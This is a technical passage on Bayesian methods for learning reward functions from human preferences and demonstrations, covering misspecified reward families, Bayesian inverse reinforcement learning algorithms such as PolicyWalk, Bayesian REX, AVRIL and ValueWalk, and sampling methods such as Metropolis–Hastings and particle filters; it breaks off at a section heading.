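Nobody can write down a full list of what makes a chatbot's answer good. A pretrained language model provides a substitute, because it turns each answer into an embedding $z$, a list of numbers that summarises the text. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares ways of adding uncertainty to reward models, includes a version with a linear reward and a Gaussian prior on its weights:

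$$R_\theta(x) = \theta \cdot z(x), \qquad \theta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \lambda^{-1} I)$$

The number of unknowns is the length of the embedding, for example 4,096, even if the network that produces it has billions of parameters. Methods that keep a belief over only these final weights, such as Bayesian REX for Atari games, are called last-layer methods. A Gaussian process on the same embeddings would be more flexible, but *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) describes Gaussian processes as less suitable for fine-tuning language models, because the computation they need grows too fast with the number of dimensions and answers.

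The learned reward can be wrong in two ways, and only one is visible in the belief. According to *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), many modern reward models are linear layers on pretrained language models. The paper's analysis assumes that the learned reward is right in the directions of the embedding space that the training data covered and can be wrong in the others. A Gaussian belief handles this case fairly well. Its variance in the uncovered directions stays as large as in the prior, because the answers provide no information about them.

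The other failure is an embedding that omits something the person cares about. Suppose one answer cites a real court case, another cites an invented one, and their embeddings are identical. Then $\theta \cdot (z_A - z_B) = 0$ for every $\theta$, so every candidate reward function gives the two answers the same reward, and the belief contains no uncertainty about the difference. Asking about this pair would have an information gain of zero, so the system would never ask. Embeddings are rarely identical, but nearly identical ones cause almost the same problem, because only very large weights could give the two answers clearly different rewards, and the prior makes such weights improbable.

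### When the family leaves out the true reward

The main objection to all these families is that a system can become more and more certain of a wrong answer. Suppose a thermostat can be set from 15 to 25 degrees, and the person's ideal is 21, with reward falling by one point for each degree away from it. The system assumes that reward is linear in temperature. With the scale fixed at one point per degree, the only two candidates are "warmer is better" and "cooler is better". They start out equally likely, and $\beta = 1$.

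The system asks about each of the ten pairs of neighbouring temperatures once a day for ten days, and the person never makes a mistake. The six pairs up to 21 degrees give 60 answers in favour of warmer, and the four pairs above it give 40 in favour of cooler. Each answer changes the odds between the two candidates by a factor of $e$, so the final odds are $e^{60-40}$, or about 485 million to one, for "warmer is better". The system is practically certain of this candidate even though 40 of the 100 answers contradicted it, and it recommends 25 degrees, which the person likes no better than 17.

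Bayesian updating normally behaves this way. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* proves that, under certain conditions, the posterior concentrates near the members of the family with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. In this setting, those are the candidates that give the person's answers the highest average log-probability. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) uses examples to show that this result needs more assumptions when the family does not contain the truth.

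The best-fitting candidate may still give bad advice. Which candidate fits best also depends on the questions. If the system had asked only about temperatures above 21, "cooler is better" would have fitted better. Active learning adds to the problem. As Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025) point out in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, it uses the faulty model both to choose the data and to interpret it. A thermostat that maximised information gain would first ask "15 or 25?", because the two candidates disagree most about that pair. The person would say 25, which is four degrees from their ideal, while 15 is six degrees away. After this one answer, the system would be 99.995% sure that warmer is better, and no further question could have an expected gain of more than 0.001 bits.

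Tang and colleagues split the error of a misspecified model into three parts: the error of the best model in the family, the distance between that model and the learned one, and a term for whether these two errors reinforce or offset each other. Their method for choosing data favors informative points, points that resemble the cases the model will later be used on, and points likely to make the errors offset. In their experiments, it did better than methods that considered informativeness alone, resemblance alone, or just those two together. Their analysis covers numerical predictions, so it does not apply directly to comparisons.

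One response is to use a richer family of reward functions. If the thermostat's candidates also included "closer to 21 is better", that candidate would predict all 100 answers correctly, and its likelihood would be higher than that of "warmer is better" by a factor of $e^{40}$, or about 2 × 10^17. It would end up far more probable even if its prior probability were only one in a million. The designer doesn't have to guess the number 21, because adding the square of the temperature as a feature would allow the reward to peak at any temperature. However, richer families need more answers, as the swimming robot example showed. Bobu and colleagues also point out that even a complex family may omit what somebody wants.

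A more modest repair is to give each answer less weight. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) studies a version of Bayes' rule that raises the likelihood to a power $\eta$ below one, with $\eta$ chosen from the data. In its experiments, this version predicted much better than standard Bayes when the model was wrong, and almost as well when it was right. With $\eta = 0.1$, the thermostat's odds after 100 answers would fall from 485 million to one to about 7 to one. The system would still recommend 25 degrees, but with enough uncertainty to justify asking more questions.

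The system can also check how well its best candidate fits the answers. If "warmer is better" were true, about 73 of the 100 answers should favour the warmer option. Only 60 did, which is three standard deviations too few. But the system can become confident in the wrong candidate before this check reveals the problem. After the first 20 answers, 12 for warmer and 8 for cooler, it already assigns the wrong candidate a probability of 98%. The shortfall at that point is only 1.3 standard deviations, which could easily be chance.

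Bobu and colleagues build such a check into the belief by treating $\beta$ as another unknown. A low $\beta$ for every candidate suggests that none of them explains the person's behaviour. They tested this on a robot arm that moved cups, with features for efficiency, closeness to the table and distance from a laptop. When a person demonstrated, somewhat imprecisely, how to keep the cup near the table, the robot inferred the right weights and a fairly high $\beta$. Distance from the person's body was not among the features, so when a simulated demonstration kept the cup away from the body, the belief spread almost evenly over the weights and concentrated on the lowest values of $\beta$. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020) uses a low $\beta$ as the signal to stop updating the weights and learn a new feature from the person.

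This check can miss a bad fit when the wrong family explains the answers moderately well. For the thermostat, the best-fitting $\beta$ is 0.41, and the odds for "warmer is better" are still about 3,300 to one. A careless person who really did like warm rooms could give the same 60 and 40 answers, but the answers contradicting "warmer is better" would be scattered over the whole range, whereas here they all lie above 21 degrees. Bobu and colleagues expect the confusion to get worse in more expressive families, where some candidate can explain almost any single input, and they think only many varied inputs can reveal the bad fit.

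## Keeping planning out of the belief update

A small family of reward functions makes the belief smaller, but updating it with Bayes' rule still requires a likelihood for every candidate. If a person has compared two flats, each likelihood can be computed from the flats' two rewards with a logistic function. If the person has instead steered a robot through a building, the likelihood depends on what else they could have done and where it would have led. Working that out is a planning problem, and its solution can differ for each candidate reward function.

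### Why demonstrations are expensive to interpret

Suppose a robot stands at a fork in a corridor. Turning left brings it to a charging station in one step, and turning right brings it to a parcel in three. Reaching either ends the task. The charging station gives a reward of 1, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor of 0.9. Turning left is therefore worth 0.9, and turning right is worth 0.729 times the parcel's reward. These are the *Q-values* of the two actions. An action's Q-value is the total discounted reward from taking it and then behaving as well as possible.

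The person turns right. If the parcel is worth two points, the Q-values are 1.46 for turning right and 0.9 for the alternative, and a logistic model with $\beta = 1$ gives this choice a probability of 64%. If the parcel is worth one point, the probability is 46%, so the turn is mild evidence for the higher value. If a locked door adds four steps to the route, the probability of turning right for a two-point parcel falls to 51%, even though the rewards haven't changed. The likelihood therefore depends on the map as well as the rewards.

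With only two routes, the system can add up the rewards directly. In general, a demonstration is a choice among all the trajectories the person could have taken, and with four moves per step and 20 steps there are about 1.1 trillion of them. Planning algorithms avoid listing these by solving one set of equations for all the states together:

$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')$$

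Here $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. One standard algorithm, policy iteration, starts with a *policy*, a rule that picks an action in each state. It calculates the policy's value, switches to better actions wherever it finds them, and repeats until nothing improves.

Calculating a policy's value exactly takes about $|S|^3$ operations for $|S|$ states, which is a million for 100 states and a trillion for 10,000. This is why a large state space takes more computation than a large list of outcomes. Adding 10,000 states to a map can change the value of every action on it, but a comparison between two flats is no harder to interpret when the catalogue grows by the same number.

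### Planning for 10,000 posterior samples

Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), put a distribution over the reward functions that could explain an expert's behaviour. Their likelihood for one action is

$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{e^{\beta Q^*(s,a,R)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta Q^*(s,b,R)}}$$

This resembles the Bradley–Terry model, with Q-values in place of rewards and every available action in place of two outcomes. The likelihood of a whole demonstration is the product of the likelihoods of its steps.

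The PolicyWalk algorithm draws posterior samples by a random walk through the space of reward functions, a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo. At each step it proposes a neighbouring reward function, then moves to it or stays put depending on how its posterior probability compares with the current one's. A simple version would solve one planning problem for the starting reward function and one for every proposal, or 10,001 problems for a chain of 10,000 samples.

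PolicyWalk needs fewer planning runs because a small change in the rewards often leaves the best policy unchanged. It keeps the current policy, calculates that policy's Q-values under the proposed rewards, and checks whether any other action would now be better. It plans again only if it finds a better action, and it starts from the old policy.

| Operation | Times in a chain of 10,000 samples |
|---|---|
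| Policy iteration from scratch | 1 |
| Recalculating the current policy's Q-values | 10,000 |
| Short policy iteration from the old policy | Once for each proposal that changes the best policy |

If one proposal in ten changed the best policy, the system would need 1,000 short planning runs. The 10,000 recalculations take little compute because a fixed policy's values are a linear function of the rewards. Once the system has inverted the relevant matrix and stored the result, changing the reward of one state in a 100-state problem only requires adding a multiple of one column of the inverse to the vector of 100 state values.

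Ramachandran and Amir tested the method on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states. In a 16-state problem, its samples closely matched the true distribution. They also proved that, for a uniform prior over a suitably narrow range of rewards, the number of steps the walk needs grows roughly as the square of the number of states. A larger state space therefore requires more steps and makes each planning problem harder.

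PolicyWalk's shortcut requires a list of states and known transition probabilities. An Atari game played from screen images has far too many states to list, so finding a good policy means training a neural network by trial and error. In *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) put the time for one posterior sample at more than ten hours on a graphics processor. At that rate, 10,000 samples would take over 11 years.

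### Comparing finished trajectories

Comparisons avoid planning during the belief update because the person chooses between two trajectories that already exist, so the system doesn't have to consider what else could have happened. For a linear reward, the system computes each likelihood by taking the dot product of the weights with the difference between two stored feature sums, then applying a logistic function. With eight weights and 20 answers, evaluating 10,000 candidate reward functions takes 1.6 million multiplications. The number of possible states doesn't affect this calculation, and the length of a trajectory matters only when the system first adds up its features.

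The system may still need planning to generate trajectories worth comparing, and it needs planning at the end to act on what it has learned. This last step can be a single planning problem, however many posterior samples there are, because Ramachandran and Amir prove that the policy with the smallest expected loss is the best policy for the average reward function.

Most current preference learning works this way. Merker and colleagues' robot picks its questions from stored trajectories, and in language-model training the judge compares two finished answers. But many useful kinds of evidence are not comparisons of finished outcomes.

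### Asking people to choose a reward function

One such kind of evidence is a hand-written reward function. *Active Inverse Reward Design* starts with a traveller who wants cheap flights, but would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. The traveller writes a reward function that penalises price and stopovers, sees the software choose the right $7 flight, and thinks the function is finished. Because the software had never picked an overnight flight, the traveller forgot to penalise them, and the software later books one.

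In 2017, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had proposed treating the written reward function as a proxy, meaning evidence about the true one. Their method, Inverse Reward Design, assumes that people tend to write proxies that produce good behaviour in the situation they are looking at. If $W$ is the set of proxies the person could have written, the likelihood of proxy $w$ under a true reward function $r$ is

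$$P(w \mid r, W) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \pi_w}[r(\xi)]\right)}{\sum_{w' \in W}\exp\left(\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \pi_{w'}}[r(\xi)]\right)}$$

where $\pi_w$ is the behaviour of an agent that optimises $w$. The denominator is expensive twice over: it has one term for every possible proxy, and each term requires a planning problem. It also differs between candidate true reward functions, so it does not cancel in Bayes' rule. With 10,000 proxies and 10,000 candidates, planning afresh for every term would mean solving 100 million problems.

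In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) reduced this computation. The agent's behaviour under a proxy does not depend on the true reward function, so they planned once per proxy, stored the trajectories, and reused them for every candidate reward function. They also replaced the open-ended request for a reward function with a choice among a few proxies, so the likelihood's denominator has only a few terms. With two proxies, the likelihood is the Bradley–Terry model applied to the average rewards of the two stored behaviours.

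The proxies came from a random pool of 100, so solving 100 planning problems was enough for the whole session. Mindermann and colleagues expected this restriction to lose little because many reward functions lead to the same behaviour. The belief covered a million candidate reward functions, and the program updated it exactly. For a query with five proxies, the update requires computing five million average rewards. With 20 features, that takes about 100 million multiplications, which a modern computer can do in well under a second.

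Choosing the query was still a problem because a pool of 100 proxies contains 75,287,520 different sets of five. The program therefore built each query greedily, starting with one random proxy and repeatedly adding whichever proxy gave the largest information gain. This takes at most 500 evaluations, and it worked as well as searching 10,000 random queries.

The first test problem was a choice among 100 flights with 20 random features. The second was a 10×10 grid with walls and 20 hot or cold objects, where the agent had to approach the hot objects and avoid the cold ones. After each of 20 queries, the program used its average reward function to plan in unseen flight lists or grids. Even randomly chosen small queries gave better results than full Inverse Reward Design after as few as five questions, and actively chosen ones did better still. The large query was more informative at first,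 but it mostly revealed which behaviour was best in the training problem. Small queries could also compare inferior options. For example, the traveller's choice between a proxy that books a $6 overnight flight and one that books an $8 daytime flight reveals how much they dislike flying overnight.

These results are less impressive than a million candidates might suggest. A million random points in 20 dimensions are about as sparse as a grid with two levels per weight, since $2^{20}$ is 1,048,576. The experiments drew the true reward function from the same million, so they tested whether the program could find an entry on its list. The simulated users answered according to the program's assumed likelihood, with the same $\beta$. The method also can't learn the weight of a feature that is absent from the training problem.

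Mindermann and colleagues did test one kind of wrong family. When the true reward function included squares and products of features, a program limited to linear reward functions became confident and then performed badly in new grids. With the right family, the program could learn the quadratic reward function even though every proxy in its questions was linear. The questions can be simpler than the reward function being learned because the likelihood depends only on how the proxies make the agent behave.

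### Learning the features first

Brown and colleagues applied stored feature sums to Atari games, where nobody had a short list of suitable features. Their method, Bayesian REX, first trains a neural network on a few demonstrations, using the rankings between them and several tasks that need no human labels. For example, the network learns to predict which action led from one screen to the next, and how much time separates two screens. Bayesian REX then freezes the network, uses its 64 outputs as features, and learns a distribution over only the 64 weights of a linear reward.

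Freezing makes a large difference. The experiments used 12 demonstrations, which make 66 pairs. If each lasted 1,000 frames and the whole network could change, every candidate reward function would require 12,000 passes through it, or 1.2 billion for 100,000 candidates. With frozen features, the 12,000 passes happen once, and each candidate then takes 768 multiplications. Brown and colleagues drew 100,000 posterior samples in about five minutes on a laptop without using its graphics processor. That is three milliseconds per sample, compared with more than ten hours for standard Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. (The five minutes do not include training the features or, afterwards, a policy.)

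In all five games, policies trained on the average reward function scored higher than the best demonstration. However, the rankings came from the true game scores, so the experiment did not test how errors in human rankings would affect the method.

Checking a policy against the samples also takes little computation. Because the reward is linear, the system can estimate the policy's average feature sums once, then multiply them by all the sampled weights. In *Beam Rider*, a policy that did nothing until the game timed out had a higher average predicted reward than any of the real policies, 102.5 against at most 57.6, although its actual score was zero. The average didn't show this policy's risk, but its fifth-percentile predicted reward was −1,557, compared with 31.5 for the best real policy.

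In *Breakout*, the warning was weaker. A policy that never released the ball, and so scored zero, had a fifth percentile of 1.0, well below the best partly trained policy (6.2) but above the worst (0.5). Brown and colleagues then added two ranked trajectories, one from this policy and one from a policy that played well. This was enough to correct the error, and the idle policy's average predicted reward fell from 41.2 to −5.0.

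Bayesian REX does not represent uncertainty about the features. If the frozen network's features omit something important, no posterior sample can include it, as with the court-case embeddings. The method also needs ranked trajectories. In small gridworlds where the only evidence was more than five optimal demonstrations, standard Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning did significantly better. Without rankings, Bayesian REX had to use comparisons that treated random behaviour as worse than the demonstrations, which loses much of the information in an expert's choice of actions.

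### Learning a reward distribution and a policy together

Hospital records contain doctors' decisions but usually no rankings between courses of treatment, and trying half-trained policies on patients would be unethical. Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to learn from such records alone. Training a policy network for their problems took minutes. Running 10,000 training runs in sequence would take about a week even if each took only one minute.

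Their method, AVRIL, trains two networks together instead. One gives a mean and a variance for the reward in each situation, and the other gives Q-values that predict the expert's actions. Training maximises a sum over the recorded steps:

$$\log \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta Q(s,b)}} - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(R)\,\|\,p(R)\big) + \lambda \log q\big(Q(s,a) - \gamma Q(s',a')\big)$$

The first term favors accurate predictions of the expert's actions. The KL term keeps the reward distribution $q$ close to the prior $p$. The last term links the networks by favoring Q-values whose implied reward at each step is probable under $q$. Because one training run replaces the whole chain, Chan and van der Schaar estimate that the speed-up roughly equals the number of samples the chain would have needed.

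AVRIL learns one set of Q-values for the entire distribution over reward functions, even though each reward function has its own Q-values. Chan and van der Schaar themselves call this "theoretically suspect". In the version they tested, the reward distribution was a separate Gaussian for each situation, so it could not represent correlations between rewards. They leave open how far the result can be from the true posterior.

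On intensive-care records, AVRIL predicted with 89.1% accuracy whether doctors put a patient on a ventilator, compared with 88.2% for the best rival method. When the decision also included antibiotics, the figures were 75.4% and 71.6%. These results show that the policy imitates doctors well, but not whether the reward distribution is right, because nobody knows the doctors' true reward function.

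A 10×10 gridworld gave a more direct test. AVRIL's reward estimates were most uncertain for the squares that the demonstrations rarely visited, as they should be. AVRIL also identified the only square with a reward, but it assigned rewards 80% and 50% as high to two squares that had none.

### Working backwards from Q-values

Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, objected to AVRIL's single set of Q-values and found a way to keep a distribution over them. Their method, ValueWalk, reverses the calculation. Going from rewards to Q-values requires planning, but going from Q-values to rewards only requires rearranging the planning equation:

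$$R(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

ValueWalk proposes Q-values, uses them directly in the likelihood, and calculates the rewards they imply to evaluate the prior, so no step of the chain requires planning. For example, if an action and the best action in the next state both have a Q-value of 3, a discount factor of 0.9 implies an immediate reward of 3 − 2.7 = 0.3. Bajgar and colleagues report that ValueWalk scaled better than PolicyWalk on finite problems and captured the posterior better than AVRIL on continuous ones.

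ValueWalk has to explore a space of Q-values, which in a finite problem has one dimension for every combination of state and action. A 100-state grid with five actions needs 500 numbers, even if eight weights could describe the reward. In continuous spaces, ValueWalk also has to approximate the sum over next states. When the only data are recorded trajectories, it uses the single next state that followed, which is a crude approximation if the same action can have very different results.

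*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) uses samples of Q-values to decide which demonstrations to request. Each request asks an expert to start from a chosen state. Ideally, the system would choose the state whose demonstration is expected to improve its policy most, but that would require computing a new posterior and a new policy for every demonstration the expert might give. With 100 starting states, 100 sampled reward functions and ten possible demonstrations for each pair, choosing a single state would take 100,000 belief updates.

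PAC-EIG instead reuses the Q-values from the current posterior samples. These give the probability of any hypothetical demonstration as a product of action probabilities, so the system can estimate information gain without updating the belief or planning again. In 10×10 gridworlds with simulated experts, the resulting policy was optimal after about 50 single-action answers. On 8×8 grids where the agent could start anywhere, PAC-EIG only roughly matched an older method.

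Simulating the hypothetical demonstrations also takes time, and more states mean more starting states to consider. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had already tried simulating more demonstrations from the starting states that looked most promising. This needed about half as many simulations to match the results of spreading them evenly.

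The evidence for active learning from demonstrations thus still comes from experiments on small grids, although PAC-EIG could in principle extend to continuous spaces. Comparisons are easier to scale, but *PAC Apprenticeship Learning* notes that they generally provide less information per question. Demonstrations are therefore worth the extra computation when planning is fast and the person can perform the task well. Comparisons are more practical for an Atari game or a long conversation.

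### When the system cannot see the state

Comparisons take more computation when the system observes only part of what happened. Suppose a robot carries a cup with a lid and can't tell whether the cup is full. Two trajectories may look equally good on its camera even though the person prefers the one that kept a full cup upright. To calculate the features, the robot has to estimate the hidden state from its observations.

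Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, analyse this case. Their system keeps a probability distribution $b$ over the hidden state. This is separate from the belief about the reward function: $b$ describes whether the cup is full, whereas the belief about reward describes how much the person minds a spill. After action $a$ and observation $o$, the update is

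$$b'(s') \propto P(o \mid s') \sum_s P(s' \mid s,a)\, b(s)$$

Each of the $|S|$ possible new states requires a sum over $|S|$ old ones, so one update takes about $|S|^2$ operations. A trajectory with $T$ steps takes about $T|S|^2$, and $N$ comparisons take about $2NT|S|^2$ because each involves two trajectories. For 200 comparisons of 50-step trajectories, at a billion operations per second, the computation times are as follows.

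| Hidden states | Operations | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 million | 0.2 seconds |
| 10,000 | 2 trillion | 33 minutes |
| 1,000,000 | 20 quadrillion | 231 days |

This calculation does not depend on the reward function, so the system can do it once per trajectory. If the robot assigns a 70% probability to the cup being full, it multiplies the spill-risk feature for a full cup by 0.7 and the one for an empty cup by 0.3, then adds the results. It sums these averaged features over the trajectory and stores the totals. Evaluating a candidate reward function is then a dot product again.

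For larger problems, Zolnouri and Cayci suggest using sparse models, in which each state leads to only a few others, or factored models, in which each state splits into parts that change separately. The system could also represent the hidden state by a limited number of samples, or train a network to estimate it directly from the history.

The accuracy of the averaged features depends on the system's model of how hidden states change and what it observes in each. Zolnouri and Cayci prove that, under certain conditions, the expected error in $b$ stays below the error added at each step divided by $1 - \alpha$, where $\alpha$ measures how strongly old errors persist. The total is at most twice the error from one step when $\alpha$ is 0.5, and at most ten times when it is 0.9. The proof requires $\alpha$ to be below one, a condition that may fail when the hidden state changes slowly or almost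 predictably, as with a cup that stays full for the whole trajectory.

More comparisons do not fix a bad model of the hidden state. In Zolnouri and Cayci's bound, quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the statistical error in the reward weights but does not reduce the error caused by wrong features. Their method produces a single estimate of the weights, so it has no distribution over them to use in choosing questions. A Bayesian learner could use the same averaged features, but if it treated them as exact, more answers could make it more certain of the wrong weights.

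## Representing the belief by samples

A grid over 20 reward weights is too large to store, even when each likelihood takes only a few multiplications. Sampling methods replace the full distribution with a few hundred or a few thousand reward functions, where more probable ones are drawn more often. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) kept 1,000 weight vectors. With 20 weights each, they would take up only 160 KB.

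To predict an answer, the system calculates its probability under each sample and takes the average. The same works for any quantity $f(w)$ that depends on the reward weights:

$$\mathbb{E}[f(w)] \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} f(w^{(m)})$$

If $f$ is the reward of an outcome, the average estimates its expected reward. If $f$ is the weight vector, the average is the posterior mean, which Bıyık and Sadigh use to estimate what the person wants.

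With independent samples, the standard error is the standard deviation of $f$ divided by $\sqrt{M}$. For a probability, that is at most 5 percentage points with 100 samples and 1.6 with 1,000. The number of weights does not appear in this formula, which is the main advantage over a grid. Samples also keep the correlations between weights, because each sample is a complete weight vector.

Samples give much worse estimates of small probabilities. If a group of reward functions has a total probability of one in 10,000, there is a 90% chance that none of them appears among 1,000 samples.

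### Metropolis–Hastings for reward weights

The difficulty is drawing the samples, since nobody can compute the normalising constant. Markov chain Monte Carlo, the method behind PolicyWalk, avoids it with a random walk whose long-run distribution is the posterior. Suppose the prior is uniform over the unit ball (all weight vectors of length one or less) and $\beta = 1$. After $n$ answers, the posterior is proportional to

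$$\tilde{p}(w) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w \cdot \psi_i}} \quad \text{for } \lVert w \rVert \le 1$$

and zero outside the ball. Here $\psi_i$ is the feature vector of the outcome the person chose minus that of the one they rejected. The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm then works as follows:

1. Start at any $w$ in the ball, such as zero.
2. Propose $w' = w + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small Gaussian step.
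3. If $w'$ is outside the ball, stay at $w$.
4. Otherwise, calculate $r = \tilde{p}(w') / \tilde{p}(w)$. If $r$ is at least one, move to $w'$. If not, move with probability $r$ and otherwise stay.
5. Record the current position, even if it has not changed, and return to step 2.

The normalising constant would appear in both the numerator and denominator of $r$, so it cancels. If a proposal lowers $\log \tilde{p}$ from −6.0 to −6.5, the walk accepts it with probability $e^{-0.5}$, or 61%. Because it sometimes accepts less probable positions, the walk visits each region in proportion to its probability instead of just climbing to the best fit. Programs usually discard the early positions, which depend on the starting point. Neighbouring positions are similar, so 1,000 consecutive ones give less information than 1,000 independent samples.

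Very small steps explore slowly, and very large ones are rarely accepted. Bıyık and Sadigh use an adaptive version, which fits the proposals to the shape of the region visited so far. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021) also uses an adaptive version.

Biyik and colleagues also speed up the sampler by replacing the Bradley–Terry likelihood with $\min(1, e^{w \cdot \psi})$, which changes the belief slightly. Under Bradley–Terry, a weight vector that favours the chosen outcome by two points gets a likelihood of 0.88, and one that favours it by 0.1 gets 0.52. The replacement gives both a likelihood of one, so it penalises wrong predictions but no longer separates confident correct predictions from marginal ones.

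### Why a single peak helps

The Bradley–Terry posterior over linear weights is log-concave, meaning that the logarithm of its density never curves upwards. The negative logarithm of one answer's likelihood is $\log(1 + e^{-w \cdot \psi})$, which is convex in $w$ because $w \cdot \psi$ is linear in $w$. Summing these terms over all the answers preserves convexity, as does adding the negative logarithm of a Gaussian prior or a uniform prior over a ball. A log-concave density cannot dip between two high points, so it has one peak, possibly with a flat top in directions that no question has tested. The belief distribution that Sadigh and colleagues used in their driving experiments was also log-concave.

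When the belief has only one peak, the walk has no minor peaks to get stuck on. Dwivedi, Chen and colleagues (2018) prove in *Log-concave sampling* that, from a good starting distribution, the number of steps a random walk needs grows at most as $d\kappa^2$. Here $d$ is the number of weights, and the condition number $\kappa$ is the ratio of the log-density's sharpest curvature to its gentlest. A variant that also follows the slope of the log-density needs about $d\kappa$ steps when $\kappa$ is no larger than $d$.

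Repeated questions about one trade-off increase $\kappa$. Suppose each weight has a Gaussian prior with variance one, and the person answers 100 questions whose feature differences all have length one and point the same way. Each answer adds at most 1/4 to the curvature in that direction, so $\kappa$ can rise from 1 to 26, and the random-walk bound becomes up to 676 times larger. Adaptive proposals help because they take short steps in the narrow direction and long ones in other directions.

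A sampler can also change one weight at a time. *Spectral gap of Metropolis-within-Gibbs under log-concavity* (Secchi and Zanella, 2025) shows that, with well-tuned steps, the time this method needs grows as $\kappa d$, improving on an earlier bound of $\kappa^2 d$. Each update also takes less computation, because changing one weight alters each $w \cdot \psi_i$ by a single product.

These theorems assume a smooth density, as with a Gaussian prior, so they do not strictly cover a density cut off at the edge of the unit ball. They also describe growth better than they predict running times. For a logistic likelihood with a normal prior, *Poincaré inequalities for Markov chains* (2022) derives an explicit speed guarantee, but its leading constant is about one billionth.

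With a neural network reward, the belief is no longer log-concave because the reward is not linear in the parameters. Swapping two hidden units, along with their connections, changes the parameters but not the reward function, so the belief has another peak of the same height. A layer of 64 units can be ordered in about 10^89 ways. These duplicate peaks are harmless because they all give the same predictions, but there can also be peaks for different reward functions. Freezing everything except the last layer restores log-concavity, which is one reason Bayesian REX could sample its 64 final weights so quickly.

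### Running the chain again after every answer

A new answer changes the posterior, so the old samples no longer follow it. The usual remedy is to run the chain again on all the answers so far, as *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) does after each response. Every step of the chain evaluates every answer, so the computation for a session grows with the square of the number of answers. With eight weights and 10,000 steps per chain, a 20-answer session takes 16.8 million multiplications and a 200-answer session takes 1.6 billion.

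That arithmetic still takes only seconds, but Biyik and colleagues say the procedure may be too slow for live use because the person must wait while the program runs the sampler and then searches for a question. They therefore choose questions in batches, which requires only one chain per batch.

The computation becomes slow with large datasets. With 100,000 comparisons and a 4,096-number embedding, a single step takes 410 million multiplications. At a billion per second, a 10,000-step chain would take over an hour, and this many weights would probably need a longer chain. Starting from the previous chain's samples reduces the number of steps, since one answer usually changes the belief only a little. In Dwivedi and colleagues' bounds, the number of steps the random walk needs grows with $d$ from a good start and with $d^2$ from a simple Gaussian centred on the peak. However, each step still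 has to go through all the answers.

### Reweighting stored samples

A particle filter reuses the old samples, called particles. Each particle has an importance weight $a_i$, which is separate from the reward weights it contains. When an answer arrives, the filter multiplies each importance weight by the likelihood of that answer alone, then rescales the importance weights to sum to one. With 1,000 particles and eight reward weights, this takes about 8,000 multiplications, regardless of how many answers came before.

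*QUIVER* (Burnat, 2026) uses 2,048 particles to learn how a decision-maker weighs three or five objectives, partly because this takes less computation than Markov chains. *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences* (Fukuda and Inoue, 2026) uses a particle filter to estimate how often a population would choose each of several products. Fukuda and Inoue value the filter because it can represent non-Gaussian distributions.

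The problem is that a few particles soon hold most of the importance weight. The usual measure is the effective sample size:

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i a_i\right)^2}{\sum_i a_i^2}$$

The effective number of particles equals the actual number when all the importance weights are the same, and one when a single particle has all the weight. If there are 1,000 equally weighted particles, and an answer has likelihood 0.9 under half of them and 0.1 under the other half, the new weights sum to 500 and their squares sum to 410. The effective number is then 500² / 410, or about 610. If each later answer splits the particles in the same proportions, independently of the earlier splits, it multiplies the effective number by about 0.61 again.

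| Answers | Likelihoods 0.6 and 0.4 | Likelihoods 0.9 and 0.1 | Likelihoods 1 and 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 962 | 610 | 500 |
| 2 | 925 | 372 | 250 |
| 5 | 822 | 84 | 31 |
| 10 | 676 | 7 | 1 |
| Information per answer | 0.03 bits | 0.53 bits | 1 bit |

In the middle column, after ten answers, about one particle predicts all ten correctly, and it holds around 35% of the importance weight. The ten or so particles that predict nine correctly hold another 39%. The effective number of particles is then 7, so the standard error of a predicted probability can be as high as 19 percentage points, compared with 1.6 at the start.

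*Resampling* draws 1,000 new particles from the existing set, in proportion to their importance weights, and then resets the weights to be equal. Burnat resamples whenever the effective number falls below half the total, which would happen after two answers in the middle column. Fukuda and Inoue resample after every answer. Drawing completely at random adds some noise, so *Sequential Rank and Preference Learning with the Bayesian Mallows Model* (2024) also implements three schemes with lower variance, such as systematic resampling.

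Resampling stops the filter from wasting computation on improbable reward functions but adds no new ones. After two answers in the middle column, 1,000 random draws would contain only about 400 distinct particles, although the effective sample size would return to 1,000. When a filter tracks something that moves, such as an aircraft, random motion soon separates the copies. A person's preferences are usually assumed to stay the same during a session, so the copies remain identical. Neither Burnat's nor Fukuda and Inoue's algorithm includes a step to separate them.

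### Why informative questions wear out the particles

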